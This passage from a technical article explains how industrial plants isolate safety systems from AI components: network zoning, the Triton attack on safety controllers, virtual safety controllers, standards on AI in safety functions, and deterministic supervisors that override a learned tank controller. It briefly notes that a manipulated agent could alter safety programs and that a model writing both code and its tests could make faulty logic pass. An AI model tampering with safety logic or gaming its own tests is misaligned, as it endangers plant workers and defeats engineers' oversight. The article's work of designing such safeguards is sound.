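The trip can still be exposed to anyone who can send it messages, even if it has its own hardware and processor. IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial systems, divides a plant's network into zones with different security requirements. Conduits, typically firewalls or one-way gateways, connect the zones. Under the standards, safety devices belong in their own zone, physically or logically separated from the rest. If a company can't separate them, the combined zone counts as a safety zone.

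A small test plant in Salzburg shows the general layout. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2026) describes the plant, which simulates machines that mould plastic parts and has four zones with firewalls between them. The first is the enterprise zone, which holds a planning tool and an intelligent assistant. The second is a buffer zone, the third is the shop floor with its PLCs, and the fourth holds older devices that can't protect themselves. Most plants will always have some equipment like this, because production machines commonly stay in use for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for office computers.

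In the bottling plant, the agent would likewise run in the enterprise zone, with the buffer zone and the control zone between it and the trip. The conduit at the safety zone would let readings out to the PLC and operator screens and block all incoming commands. Engineers would change the safety program only from a computer inside the safety zone.

Firewalls depend on people configuring them correctly. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, applies a security approach that trusts no user or machine merely for being inside the network and assumes that an intruder is already there. The guide recommends separating control systems from safety systems but warns that segmentation alone "is not foolproof". Someone can bridge an air gap, misconfigure a virtual network or write a firewall rule that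 lets too much through. CISA therefore advises companies not to buy equipment that relies on isolation alone.

Strict access controls can also endanger a plant, because an operator who can't log in during an emergency may be unable to stop a machine. CISA therefore calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests short-lived, closely audited accounts for it. It also generally prefers digital signatures to full encryption, because an expired certificate won't halt operations if messages remain readable. For the tank, connecting the trip's gauge and valve to the safety controller with dedicated wires is simpler still, because closing the valve then requires no login or network.

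### Who can change the safety program

The best-known attack on a safety system succeeded largely because the intruders had gained access that allowed them to change it. In 2017, they entered the network of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and installed malware, now known as Triton or Trisis, on its safety controllers. That December, FireEye, the security company that responded to the incident, reported that the intruders had gained remote access to an engineering workstation for the safety system and used it to reprogram the controllers. Some controllers detected a mismatch between the code in their redundant processors and shut the process down. In an indictment unsealed in 2022, US prosecutors cited two emergency shutdowns and alleged that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing to operate normally.

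The plant had dedicated safety controllers with redundant processors, so its physical and execution independence were good. But outsiders could reach the workstation, which could change the safety program. Schneider Electric, the maker of the controllers, said someone had left the key switch in the position that permits programming. Redundant processors protect against a fault in one of them, but not against a bad program loaded into all of them. In the common-cause formula, β for such a change is 100%. The mismatch that stopped the plant came from a flaw in the intruders' work, which designers cannot rely on.

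An agent with access to such a workstation could make the same kind of change by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn in their AI guidance that attackers can use AI systems to bypass functional safety measures. An agent that helps engineers write packaging code should therefore not run on a computer that can also load the safety program. This matters especially where engineers use one tool for both, which Siemens' *Programming Guideline for S7-1200/1500* (2018) lists as an advantage.

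Controllers treat monitoring differently from making changes. ABB's instructions for one of its safety controllers list downloads, online changes and writing or forcing values among the commands that end safe operation, while monitoring variables does not. A plant can therefore let an AI component see the trip's readings without giving it any means of changing them. For changes to the logic of critical systems, CISA's zero-trust guide recommends multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In plants, that second proof is often physical access, such as turning a key in a locked cabinet, which a software agent can't do even if it has obtained a password.

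The guide also calls for a formal review of every change, including its effect on safety systems, and a full backup before and after the change. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Applications* adds two steps for loading a program. Someone compares the program's safety signature, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one on record, and engineers test the complete system before it starts operating. A matching signature shows that the controller has the approved program, but that program may still contain errors, which the test can reveal.

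Technicians bypass the tank's trip to test its gauge without closing the valve, and the trip protects nothing until they remove the bypass. An eight-hour bypass once a year adds 8 / 8,760 ≈ 0.9 × 10⁻³ to the trip's PFDavg of 8.8 × 10⁻³, which keeps the trip just inside SIL 2. If they forget to remove the bypass for 30 days, it adds 720 / 8,760 ≈ 0.08, and over that year the trip fails on about one demand in eleven, although every component works. A bypass should therefore require a key, show on the operator's screen and end automatically.

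If a company detects an intruder on its safety network, it no longer knows whether its trips will work. CISA suggests shutting down operations in that case, because this can limit the damage to lost money, but it sees little reason to shut down for an intruder on a disconnected engineering workstation. If the intruder is on the tank's safety network, someone should close the inlet by hand before anyone examines the controller.

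### Safety controllers on shared servers

A virtual PLC is PLC software running on a general-purpose computer, often alongside other virtual PLCs. Safety controllers long seemed unsuited to this. CODESYS, a German maker of PLC software, previously based its certified safety product on two-channel hardware, according to its *Coded Processing in virtual safety controllers* (2023). In January 2025, CODESYS (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had certified a virtual safety controller for SIL 3 on standard hardware. Two months later, Siemens (2025) announced its own TÜV-certified virtual safety controller and called it the first on the market, which appears to conflict with CODESYS's earlier announcement. The Siemens controller also reaches SIL 3, and Automation World's *Failsafe Virtual PLC* reports that pilot customers already use it.

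The CODESYS product relies on the same principle as the shared Siemens controller. CODESYS's *Virtual safety controller according to IEC 61508 SIL3 without hardware binding* describes two software channels, one for the original program and one for a coded version, that run one after the other on a single processor core. The software constantly compares the two channels, and safe communication protocols protect the messages to the input and output modules.

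Because the coding detects corrupted data, the server needs few special features. According to a September 2026 data sheet from CODESYS, no particular memory protection is required, and ordinary control exchanges data with the safety controller through shared memory. The safety controller needs a second, independent time source, because a program with only one clock might not detect that it was running late if that clock had slowed down too.

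The data sheet gives the response time as twice the watchdog time plus twice the cycle time. The watchdog time is the longest delay the system tolerates before it reacts. With a watchdog time of 100 milliseconds and a cycle time of 20 milliseconds, the response time is 240 milliseconds. That hardly matters for the tank, where 15 seconds are available for the trip, but the ram of a press moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 12 cm before the brake received its command.

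CODESYS also claims a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 1.1 million years. This would do little to make the tank's trip more reliable, because the trip's valve fails 13,000 times as often. The figure excludes mistakes in the plant's own safety program. The product also comes with conditions, including that users apply the workarounds in a list of known errors.

Controllers that share a server can fail from a common cause. CODESYS advertises replacing any number of physical PLCs with one platform, so a failed power supply or a bad update could stop every controller on it. For a row of tanks, this would close every trip valve at once, which is safe but expensive. But if the same server ran the cooling pumps of a reactor, the plant would lose ordinary control and the reactor's protection together. Such a reactor needs at least a second server, with its own power and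 a different update schedule.

Virtual controllers also give more people authority over safety. Whoever administers the server can stop, delete or replace the controllers on it, and CODESYS advertises that users can set them up and delete them "with or without Linux knowledge". If an administrator deletes the tank's safety controller, the output module stops receiving messages and the valve closes. If the administrator replaces it with a controller that has a valid but outdated program, the coding won't detect the mistake, and only the signature check or a functional test will.

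Siemens offers its virtual controllers and its industrial AI software on the same platform. Audi uses the ordinary virtual controllers on a car body assembly line and the AI software to find weld spatter on car bodies. The two products can share a platform without running on the same computer. The certification is meant to cover crashes of ordinary software running next to the safety program, but it can't determine who holds the administrator's password. If a company lets an agent manage its AI software on such a platform, the agent's account must have no rights over the safety controllers.

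## Whether AI may take part in a safety function

The safety controllers described so far contain no AI, and most of the effort goes into isolating them from other software. But gauges and switches cannot detect every hazard, so engineers have begun to ask whether a trained model could be part of a safety function. The main guide to this question is *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, a joint technical report of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC. Because it is a technical report, it informs designers but sets no requirements.

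TR 5469 covers three relations between AI and safety functions. AI can carry out part of a safety function, for example when a camera model decides that a robot must stop. A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, as the tank's trip would if a learned controller operated the inlet valve. Engineers can also use AI to design a safety function that itself contains no AI.

### Usage levels and technology classes

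ISO/IEC (2024) divides these relations further into six usage levels. The examples in the last column apply them to the bottling plant.

| Usage level | Role of the AI component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A camera model stops a mobile robot when it detects a person |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for early signs of a failing level gauge |
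| B1 | Helps only during development, for a function that can then decide automatically | A language model drafts the trip's program |
| B2 | Helps only during development, with no automatic decisions | A language model suggests extra test cases for an engineer |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller fills the tank |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because the plant separates the two and controls the component's behaviour | A model forecasts sales on an office server |

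The learned controller belongs at level C because it changes how often the trip has to act, which is ISO/IEC's example for that level. Suppose it lets the liquid reach 3.80 m once a month, where the old controller did so once in ten years. The trip is unchanged, but it now works in high-demand mode, in which the same hardware rates only SIL 1. Almost every hidden failure of the trip now leads to an overflow before the next proof test can reveal it. Such failures occur about 0.018 times a year, so the tank could overflow about once in 57 years, compared with once in 1,100 years before. A conventional trip can guard an AI controller, but the plant has to recalculate the trip's reliability for the new demand rate.

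A second scale classifies the technology by whether engineers can show that it is safe enough to use. AI is Class I if they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards, Class II if those standards are insufficient but additional methods can fill the gap, and Class III if no known methods can. One component may contain parts in different classes. For example, the software libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

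Whether an AI model may take part in a safety function depends largely on whether anyone understands the relationship it has learned. A model that estimates the tank's inflow from valve position and pump pressure should follow known hydraulics, so an engineer can check it against an equation. An engineer can't do this for a model that detects people in camera images, because no equation describes what a person looks like. ISO/IEC also points out that training favours common cases over rare ones, which are the cases a safety function exists to handle. If the tank reaches 3.80 m once in ten years, ten years of plant data contain only one example. If a model keeps learning in service, its behaviour also gradually moves away from what the engineers tested.

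### A forecast next to an emergency shutdown

The hydrogen system from Flehmig and colleagues shows how AI can work alongside a safety function without being part of it. When one of 29 sensors first detects hydrogen, seven small neural networks spend ten seconds estimating how fast the gas is leaking. A statistical model then forecasts the concentration throughout the room, with a range of uncertainty. If the forecast approaches the 4% at which the conventional shutdown system acts on its own, the display recommends steps such as slower fuelling or more ventilation, and an operator decides whether to take them.

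The team trained and tested the models on 22 experiments and 10 simulations of hydrogen leaking into a channel 5.8 m long. When the statistical model received the true leak rate, its forecasts for the test experiments were off by 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen on average. In real use the true rate is unknown, and with the networks' estimate in its place, the average error rose to 2.5 points, more than half of the 4% limit. The model's 95% ranges were conservative, containing 99% of the measurements, but they were almost 13 points wide on average, so many of them must have covered both harmless and flammable concentrations. A forecast like this may give an operator a useful early hint, but it would be a poor basis for an automatic trip.

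Flehmig and colleagues place their system at level D. Level C seems to fit better, because the forecast is meant to make operators act before the shutdown system has to, which changes the demand rate. The forecast could also raise that rate, since an operator who sees a reassuring forecast may leave the ventilation off until the shutdown system has to act. The forecast also uses copies of readings from the shutdown system's own sensors, so a sensor that reads too low causes errors in both. A plant with such a system should therefore size its shutdown system for the demand rate expected without the forecast.

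### Keeping AI out, letting it add stops, or certifying it

The simplest policy is to allow no trained model between the sensor and the final element. This is clearly right for the tank, where a gauge measures the hazard directly and a model would add only new ways to fail. The general argument for it is that nobody can yet show that a model fails rarely enough. Flehmig and colleagues write that the low failure rates required of safety systems "remain unachievable for data-driven models".

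An existing route for software that has already been in service, called "proven in use", relies on a documented record of operation. To conclude with 95% confidence that a function fails on less than one demand in 100, the limit for SIL 2, a company needs about 300 demands in a row without a failure. At one demand every ten years, that takes 3,000 years on one tank, or 30 years on 100 identical tanks. Retraining the model creates a different product, so the count arguably starts again. Tests can present 300 demands in an afternoon, but they count as evidence only if those demands resemble the ones the plant will face.

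The case for letting AI take part in a safety function is weakest for language models. CISA advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. CISA also warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial plants must satisfy.

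Excluding AI has a drawback where simple sensors miss the hazard. A mobile robot's laser scanner typically measures distances in one plane near the floor. It reacts to a carton as it does to a leg, and it may miss someone leaning into the robot's path from a platform. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such sensors cannot tell a trained operator from an intruder, or normal work from a dangerous movement. The result is either needless stops or unnoticed danger. A camera model might recognise the person on the platform. Though imperfect, it may be the only automatic protection against that hazard unless the plant puts up a fence or slows the robots down.

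Plants can get some of this benefit by letting AI add warnings and stops but never cancel them. The robot stops if either the scanner or the camera model detects a person. If the scanner misses one person in 1,000 and the camera misses one in ten of those, both miss only one in 10,000. If the camera fails completely, the scanner still works as before. Similarly, the tank's safety program could set the trip level at 3.80 m or the model's proposal, whichever is lower. A proposal of 3.60 m would take effect, but one of 4.10 m would change nothing. ISO/IEC puts AI that only provides extra risk reduction at level C, provided its failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable.

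False stops are the main objection to this policy. A camera that takes 25 images a second takes 720,000 in an eight-hour shift. If the model wrongly detects a person in one image in a million, the robot makes about seven needless stops in ten shifts. If the scanner misses a person in front of the robot once in 1,000 shifts, there are 720 false stops for each useful one, and the staff will soon look for a way to switch off the camera. Requiring a person to appear in several images in a row before the robot stops can reduce false stops, but it also delays the real ones. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

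Some stops are also dangerous, as with the reactor that needs cooling or the robot in a fire exit. AI can therefore freely trigger only actions that are safe at any time, which for a robot might mean slowing down. Drift, the loss of accuracy when conditions move away from the training data, is less of a problem here. If new uniforms confuse the camera, the plant loses the extra protection but still has the scanner. But if managers have removed a fence because the camera works so well, the plant now depends on the model, even if the model is still documented as extra protection.

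Adding stops also cannot reduce needless stops, the other advantage that Huang and colleagues claim for AI perception. To do that, the camera model has to classify the obstacle as a carton and cancel the scanner's stop so that the robot can drive on. A person misclassified as a carton would then have no protection. Anyone who wants this advantage has to certify the model as part of the safety function, at level A1.

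Huang and colleagues built a prototype meant to lead towards such a certificate. They aim for performance level d in ISO 13849-1, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, with a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. Two identical small computers each run a model that detects people in camera images, and they monitor each other. The system took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average to get from image to decision and never more than 58, in which time a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 9 cm. These times come from 10,000 cycles, roughly six minutes of operation, so slower cases may well exist. The computers detected a stalled AI processor within about 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage within 38.

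None of these measurements shows how often the model overlooks a person, which is what a certifier would most need to know. The second computer does little to prevent such misses, because if the model overlooks a crouching worker on one computer, it will probably overlook the same worker on the other. This is a common-cause failure, which adding identical hardware does not remove.

The more ambitious abilities did worse. Huang and colleagues used a separate workstation to test how well the system recognised unusual objects and unusual behaviour. Their score is the probability that the system rates a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The system averaged 0.68 for objects, with 0.45 on one of three data sets, and 0.75 for behaviour. The abilities that make AI perception attractive are therefore also the furthest from certification. For now, the most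 defensible use of AI near a safety function seems to be letting it add stops that are always safe, without relying on any of them.

### When a language model drafts the safety logic

Huang and colleagues also use a language model at the design stage. They instruct it to act as a senior functional safety expert and to interpret ISO 13849-1 for a robot that works near people. It supplies quantities such as the highest relative speed and the braking distance, which then go into a predicate, a statement that is either true or false at any moment:

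the robot may continue if d ≥ v_max × T_stop + 1.5 × d_brake

Here d is the distance between person and robot, v_max is the highest speed at which they can approach each other, T_stop is the delay from camera image to stop signal, and d_brake is the robot's longest braking distance. The language model plays no part in the decision once the robot is running, and the same values always give the same result. In ISO/IEC's scheme, the language model is at level B1. The camera model that supplies d is still at level A1, so the complete safety function includes AI.

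If a conventional sensor measured the distance, the predicate would not depend on AI during operation, and the robot would stop exactly as before even without the language model. But any mistake the model made in the draft would stay in the logic as a systematic failure.

The predicate itself shows how this can happen. For example, a robot drives at 1.0 m/s and brakes evenly to a halt within 0.30 m, which takes 0.6 seconds. A person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, and the signal delay is 0.058 seconds. The predicate requires a distance of 2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.30 ≈ 0.60 m. During the delay, the robot and the person approach each other by 0.15 m. The robot then needs 0.30 m to brake, while the person walks another 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m. The distance needed is therefore 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.96 = 1.41 m. At 0.60 m, the robot would still be moving at about 0.7 m/s when it hit the person.

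The margin of half a braking distance is too small to cover the person's own movement while the robot brakes. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people, accounts for that movement. ISO 13849-1, the standard the language model had to interpret, is mainly about the reliability of control systems and contains no formula for this distance. Huang and colleagues say that engineers must verify the predicates, but their experiments test timing and fault detection, not whether the predicates are correct.

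An engineer can check this logic by hand because it fits on one line, so the mistake is easier to find than one inside a trained network. But the check has to be independent of the draft. A reviewer who starts from the model's formula may confirm its arithmetic and miss the omitted term, so it is better to work out the required distance from the standard first and then compare it with the model's result. The same model should not write both the program and its tests. If it misreads the tank's drawing and sets the trip level at 4.05 m, it may also write a test that expects 4.05 m, and the program will pass. Using one model to draft both the ordinary control code and the trip risks putting the same misunderstanding into both layers.

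Engineers already rely on compilers to translate safety programs into machine code. A compiler follows fixed rules and normally gives the same result for the same program, so its users can build up evidence of its reliability over the years. A language model may write different drafts for the same request, so engineers have to check each one as they would a new colleague's work. After approval, engineers should lock the program with its signature. If the model could revise the logic while the plant was running, it would no longer be a design tool.

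### What standards and EU law allow

ISO/IEC notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The software part of IEC 61508's 2010 edition lists AI for correcting faults as a possible technique but marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, so a designer who wanted to use it at those levels would have to justify the choice. IEC has been working on a new edition, but detailed rules for AI are being developed in a separate series, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

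TS 22440 is meant to succeed TR 5469 and covers the same three relations. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, according to BSI, the British standards body. The German standards institute DIN's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with the existing functional safety standards and Part 2 as guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues also describe the series as still under development, so a company that wants to certify a model today has no finished AI standard to certify it against. Because the series covers AI inside safety functions, it is unlikely to ban AI from them altogether.

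EU law does not ban AI from safety functions either. The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and would cover the plant's robots and packaging line. It allows machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform safety functions, but an independent body has to assess it. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Its software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. It is less clear whether a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes counts as self-evolving. If a robot maker wrongly decides that it does not, it will have sold machines without a required assessment.

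The EU's AI Act also permits AI in safety roles. It classes many such uses as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed those duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists itself, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. Since the Machinery Regulation already contains requirements for AI, a robot maker has to check how far the AI Act's duties also apply.

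Medicine factories may face a stricter rule. In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to its rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which protect patients and product quality rather than workers. For critical uses, the draft accepts only models that no longer learn and always give the same output for the same input. Such a model could inspect vials for cracks after thorough testing. The draft rules out generative AI and language models for critical uses, so a language model could not decide whether a batch was fit for sale. The draft allows them in less critical work if qualified staff check the results.

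## Supervising an AI controller with simpler logic

If a learned controller lets the example tank reach 3.80 m once a month, the trip acts far more often than its designers planned. A plant can reduce demands on the trip with a supervisor, a simple deterministic component that checks an AI controller's outputs and can replace them. The supervisor is part of the ordinary control system and acts at a lower tank level than the trip, so the trip should rarely be needed.

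Suppose the learned controller sends the PLC a new inflow setpoint every second, between 0 and 0.02 m³/s, and the PLC moves the control valve until the flow matches. Its goals are to fill the tank while electricity for the pump is cheap and to keep enough liquid ready for the packaging line. Nobody can review a setpoint every second, so the check has to be automatic.

### Two controllers and a switching rule

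The best-known design for such a check is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

A capable but unproven controller runs the plant most of the time, and a simple controller with proven behaviour is ready to take over. A decision module checks a switching rule in every cycle and, when a switch is needed, hands over control while the simple controller can still recover the plant. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as an architecture for process control in which engineers certify the decision module and the simple controller in advance, but the capable controller does not need to be certified.

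For the tank, the decision module is the supervisor and the simple controller is the fallback, the conventional mode the plant returns to. The old PLC program can serve as the fallback, since it has a level setpoint of 3.00 m and shuts the control valve completely if the level is far above that.

Supervising a complex program with simpler logic is easier when the program sorts lists. A checker can test whether the list is in order, discard it if it isn't, and run a slower, proven program instead. A plant can't discard liquid that has already entered a tank, so the rule for switching to the simpler controller has to act before a mistake causes damage.

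The unproven controller can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn and his F-16 went into a dive. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a system doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can retrain an AI controller without verifying the supervisor again. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

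### Deriving the rule for the tank

A switching rule must act before the plant reaches its limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it is no longer safe, because the brakes can't stop it in time.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all safety limits, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. A common switching rule shifts the boundary of the recoverable states inwards by the greatest distance the system can travel in one time step.

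The supervisor's limit is the trip level of 3.80 m, because it is supposed to prevent demands on the trip. The gauge takes 2 seconds to register a new level and the control valve takes 8 seconds to close. At the fastest rise of 0.01 m/s, the level climbs 0.10 m in those 10 seconds, so the fallback can recover the tank from levels up to 3.70 m. The supervisor works in cycles of one second, reading the gauge at the start of each cycle and sending its command at the end. If the level passes the limit just after a reading, up to 1 second goes by before the next reading and another second before the command, which costs another 0.02 m. The whole delay is 12 seconds:

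takeover level = 3.80 − 0.01 × 12 = 3.68 m

This assumes full flow until the valve has closed. If the flow falls evenly as the valve closes, half as much liquid enters during those 8 seconds, and the level stops at about 3.76 m.

The supervisor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it returned control at 3.67 m, the learned controller might open the valve again at once, and the two controllers would alternate every few seconds. The plant could require the level to fall to 3.40 m first. It could also leave the fallback in charge after a third takeover in one day until an engineer has found the cause.

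The result is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. The table shows how far the liquid would rise in the worst case if the trip did not act.

| Condition | Calculation | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as designed | 3.68 + 0.01 × 12 | 3.80 m |
| Valve takes 11 seconds to close, not 8 | 3.68 + 0.01 × 15 | 3.83 m |
| New pump raises the inflow by a quarter | 3.68 + 0.0125 × 12 | 3.83 m |
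| Gauge reads 5 cm low | 3.73 + 0.01 × 12 | 3.85 m |
| Gauge stuck at 3.20 m | The supervisor never acts | Overflow |

Each of the four faults creates a demand on the trip. To allow for the slow valve and the inaccurate gauge together, the plant would have to lower the takeover level to 3.80 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 3.60 m. No takeover level helps against the stuck gauge, because the learned controller, the supervisor and the fallback all use the same reading. The supervisor could instead use the higher of the readings from the control gauge and the trip's gauge, which the PLC is allowed to read. One stuck gauge would then not disable the supervisor.

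Shared hardware is a similar weakness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a plant only from faults in the complex controller. If the learned controller and the supervisor share a computer, a crash stops both. The supervisor and the fallback should therefore run on the PLC, and the learned controller on a separate machine.

For most equipment, finding the recoverable states takes more than a subtraction. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, work with a mobile robot that has to follow a path. They calculate in advance the positions and headings from which each of several proven controllers can bring the robot back to the path, and combine these results while it drives. If the calculated region is too small, the robot switches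 to a slower controller unnecessarily, and if it is too large, the switch may come too late. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average but up to 4.13 milliseconds, and a designer has to use the longest time in the calculation.

### Limiting outputs and barrier functions

Clipping is simpler than switching. The PLC replaces any setpoint outside a fixed range with the nearest permitted value:

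inflow = max(0, min(0.02, proposed inflow))

Clipping the proposed inflow stops a value of 300 m³/s, but it can't prevent an overflow. If the packaging line has stopped, a permitted inflow of 0.02 m³/s still fills the tank to the trip level. Clipping would work much better if the learned controller wrote a level setpoint instead. With the setpoint clipped to a maximum of 3.40 m, the PLC's own level control would stop the filling. Which value an AI component may write can matter more than how that value is checked.

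A control barrier function reduces the AI controller's output gradually. It measures the margin b between the plant and a limit, and the filter accepts only outputs that satisfy this condition, with γ as a positive constant:

db/dt ≥ −γ × b

The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. For the tank, the designer can set b = 3.68 − level, which leaves room for the 12-second delay. The level changes at a rate of (inflow − outflow) / 2 m², so the condition becomes:

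inflow ≤ outflow + 2 × γ × (3.68 − level)

With γ = 0.05 per second and an assumed outflow of zero, the filter permits the full 0.02 m³/s up to a level of 3.48 m. It permits half of that at 3.58 m and none at 3.68 m. The learned controller remains active throughout and may never detect a switch.

Accounting for the real outflow would let the plant fill faster, but only if the flow meter is right. If the meter still shows 0.005 m³/s after the packaging line has stopped, the filter keeps letting liquid in until the level reaches 3.73 m. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when a plant differs significantly from its model.

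| Method | Effect on the tank | What the designer must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Inflow stays between 0 and 0.02 m³/s | The permitted range of each output | A permitted inflow can still overfill the tank |
| Switching | The fallback closes the valve from 3.68 m | The fastest rise, the longest delay and what the fallback can recover from | Sudden, and often earlier than necessary |
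| Barrier function | Permitted inflow falls to zero between 3.48 and 3.68 m | An equation for how each output changes the margin | A wrong equation or measurement gives a wrong limit |

Researchers disagree about how smoothly barrier functions work. Hobbs and colleagues list smooth, minimal corrections among the advantages of barrier functions. Jäger and colleagues, who favour switching, say that small fluctuations near the limit can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators. In the tank, a ripple of 1 cm would change the permitted inflow by 0.001 m³/s, or 5% of the maximum, so the valve would make frequent small movements.

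Jäger and colleagues' second objection is more serious for complicated equipment, where the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle and may find no solution or finish too late. They also see problems with blending, which mixes the outputs of both controllers, because the two can cancel each other out.

All these methods assume that engineers can prove something about the plant in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to prove that the fallback controller is safe and instead checks that controller's commands during operation. This could help with equipment that has no simple, proven fallback. The tank doesn't need it, because closing a valve is easy to analyse.

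### NE 194, an interface for outside controllers

A switching rule determines when the plant should stop using the AI controller. Engineers also have to decide how the controller connects and disconnects. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, addresses this in its recommendation NE 194, which defines a standard interface between a process control system and external applications for advanced process control. NAMUR's examples include model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the plant, optimisation, and soft sensors, which calculate values that no instrument measures. A learned controller that sends setpoints from a separate computer needs much the same interface.

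The first element is a state machine, a fixed set of modes with rules for moving between them. It takes the application through defined steps for preparation, switching on and switching off. In the tank's preparation step, the PLC could compare the learned controller's first setpoint with the current inflow and leave the controller off if they differ by more than 0.002 m³/s. Without this check, the valve might jump at the handover.

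Validity checks cover both the process data sent to the application and the values it returns. Engineers configure limits, gradients and freeze times for these checks. A limit rejects an inflow of 0.03 m³/s. A gradient is a maximum rate of change. The tank's level can't rise faster than 0.01 m/s, so a reading that jumps by half a metre in a second must be wrong. A freeze time is the longest time a value may stay exactly the same. If the level reading doesn't change for ten seconds while the inlet is open and the packaging line is stopped, this suggests a stuck gauge, which the 3.68 m rule cannot detect.

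The watchdog checks whether the application is still available. For example, the learned controller could send the PLC a number that increases every second, and the PLC would switch to the fallback after three seconds without a new one. This detects a crashed program or a broken connection, but not a controller that keeps updating the number while sending bad setpoints.

NE 194 also covers write access, which determines when the application may change values in the control system. The PLC should accept an inflow setpoint only in the "on" mode and ignore one that arrives after the controller has been switched off. The recommendation also provides for alarms, notifications, and a display in the control system from which operators run the application.

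Fallback logic defines what happens after an AI component is switched off. Holding the inflow at its last value would be dangerous if that value was 0.02 m³/s, so the tank returns to its old PLC program. A soft sensor needs fallback logic too, even though it moves no valve, because other programs may keep using its last value. NE 194 also covers partial operation. For example, if a learned controller ran both the inlet valve and a mixer, fallback logic might take over only the valve while the learned controller continued to run the mixer.

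These elements govern the connection, and NAMUR's summary of them does not include a calculation of whether the plant can still recover. An inflow of 0.02 m³/s at a level of 3.75 m could pass every limit, gradient and freeze check, so the plant also needs the switching rule or a barrier function.

### Two proposals with three layers

Language models are too slow to set the inflow every second. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) recommends using them to adjust goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast, certified control loop keeps the plant stable. It treats a slow answer as an ordinary delay in the loop. If an answer takes 30 seconds, the tank's level may have risen by 0.30 m since the model received its data, so the PLC has to check the proposal against the current level.

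Du and Chan treat a language model's invented or wrong answers as a disturbance of limited size. The model itself does not guarantee this limit, but clipping can impose one. They present their stability argument as a design template, and call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (Bahrpeyma and Reichelt, August 2026) describes a design for factories that similarly separates slow and fast AI. MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several controllers learn by trial and error to pursue a shared goal. A language model in the semantic layer interprets instructions and proposes goals. In the bottling plant, it might read a rush order and propose a full tank by six o'clock. Learned controllers in the adaptive layer would coordinate the inlet, the packaging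 line and the robots. Below them, an assured execution layer contains conventional controllers, runtime monitors, limits on actions and, where required, an independently certified safety PLC.

Bahrpeyma and Reichelt call this lowest layer "assured" rather than merely "deterministic" because a deterministic program guarantees neither that the complete system behaves the same way each time nor that its behaviour is safe. If the supervisor's readings cross a busy network and arrive between one and five seconds late, it will take over at different levels on different days, even if its program is deterministic. A deterministic program will also apply a wrong limit every time. Assurance has to come from evidence about the whole chain, such as verified limits and certified components.

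The assured layer can contain both the supervisor and the trip, which a plant should keep apart. A designer who treats the layer as one block might give them the same gauge, processor and password.

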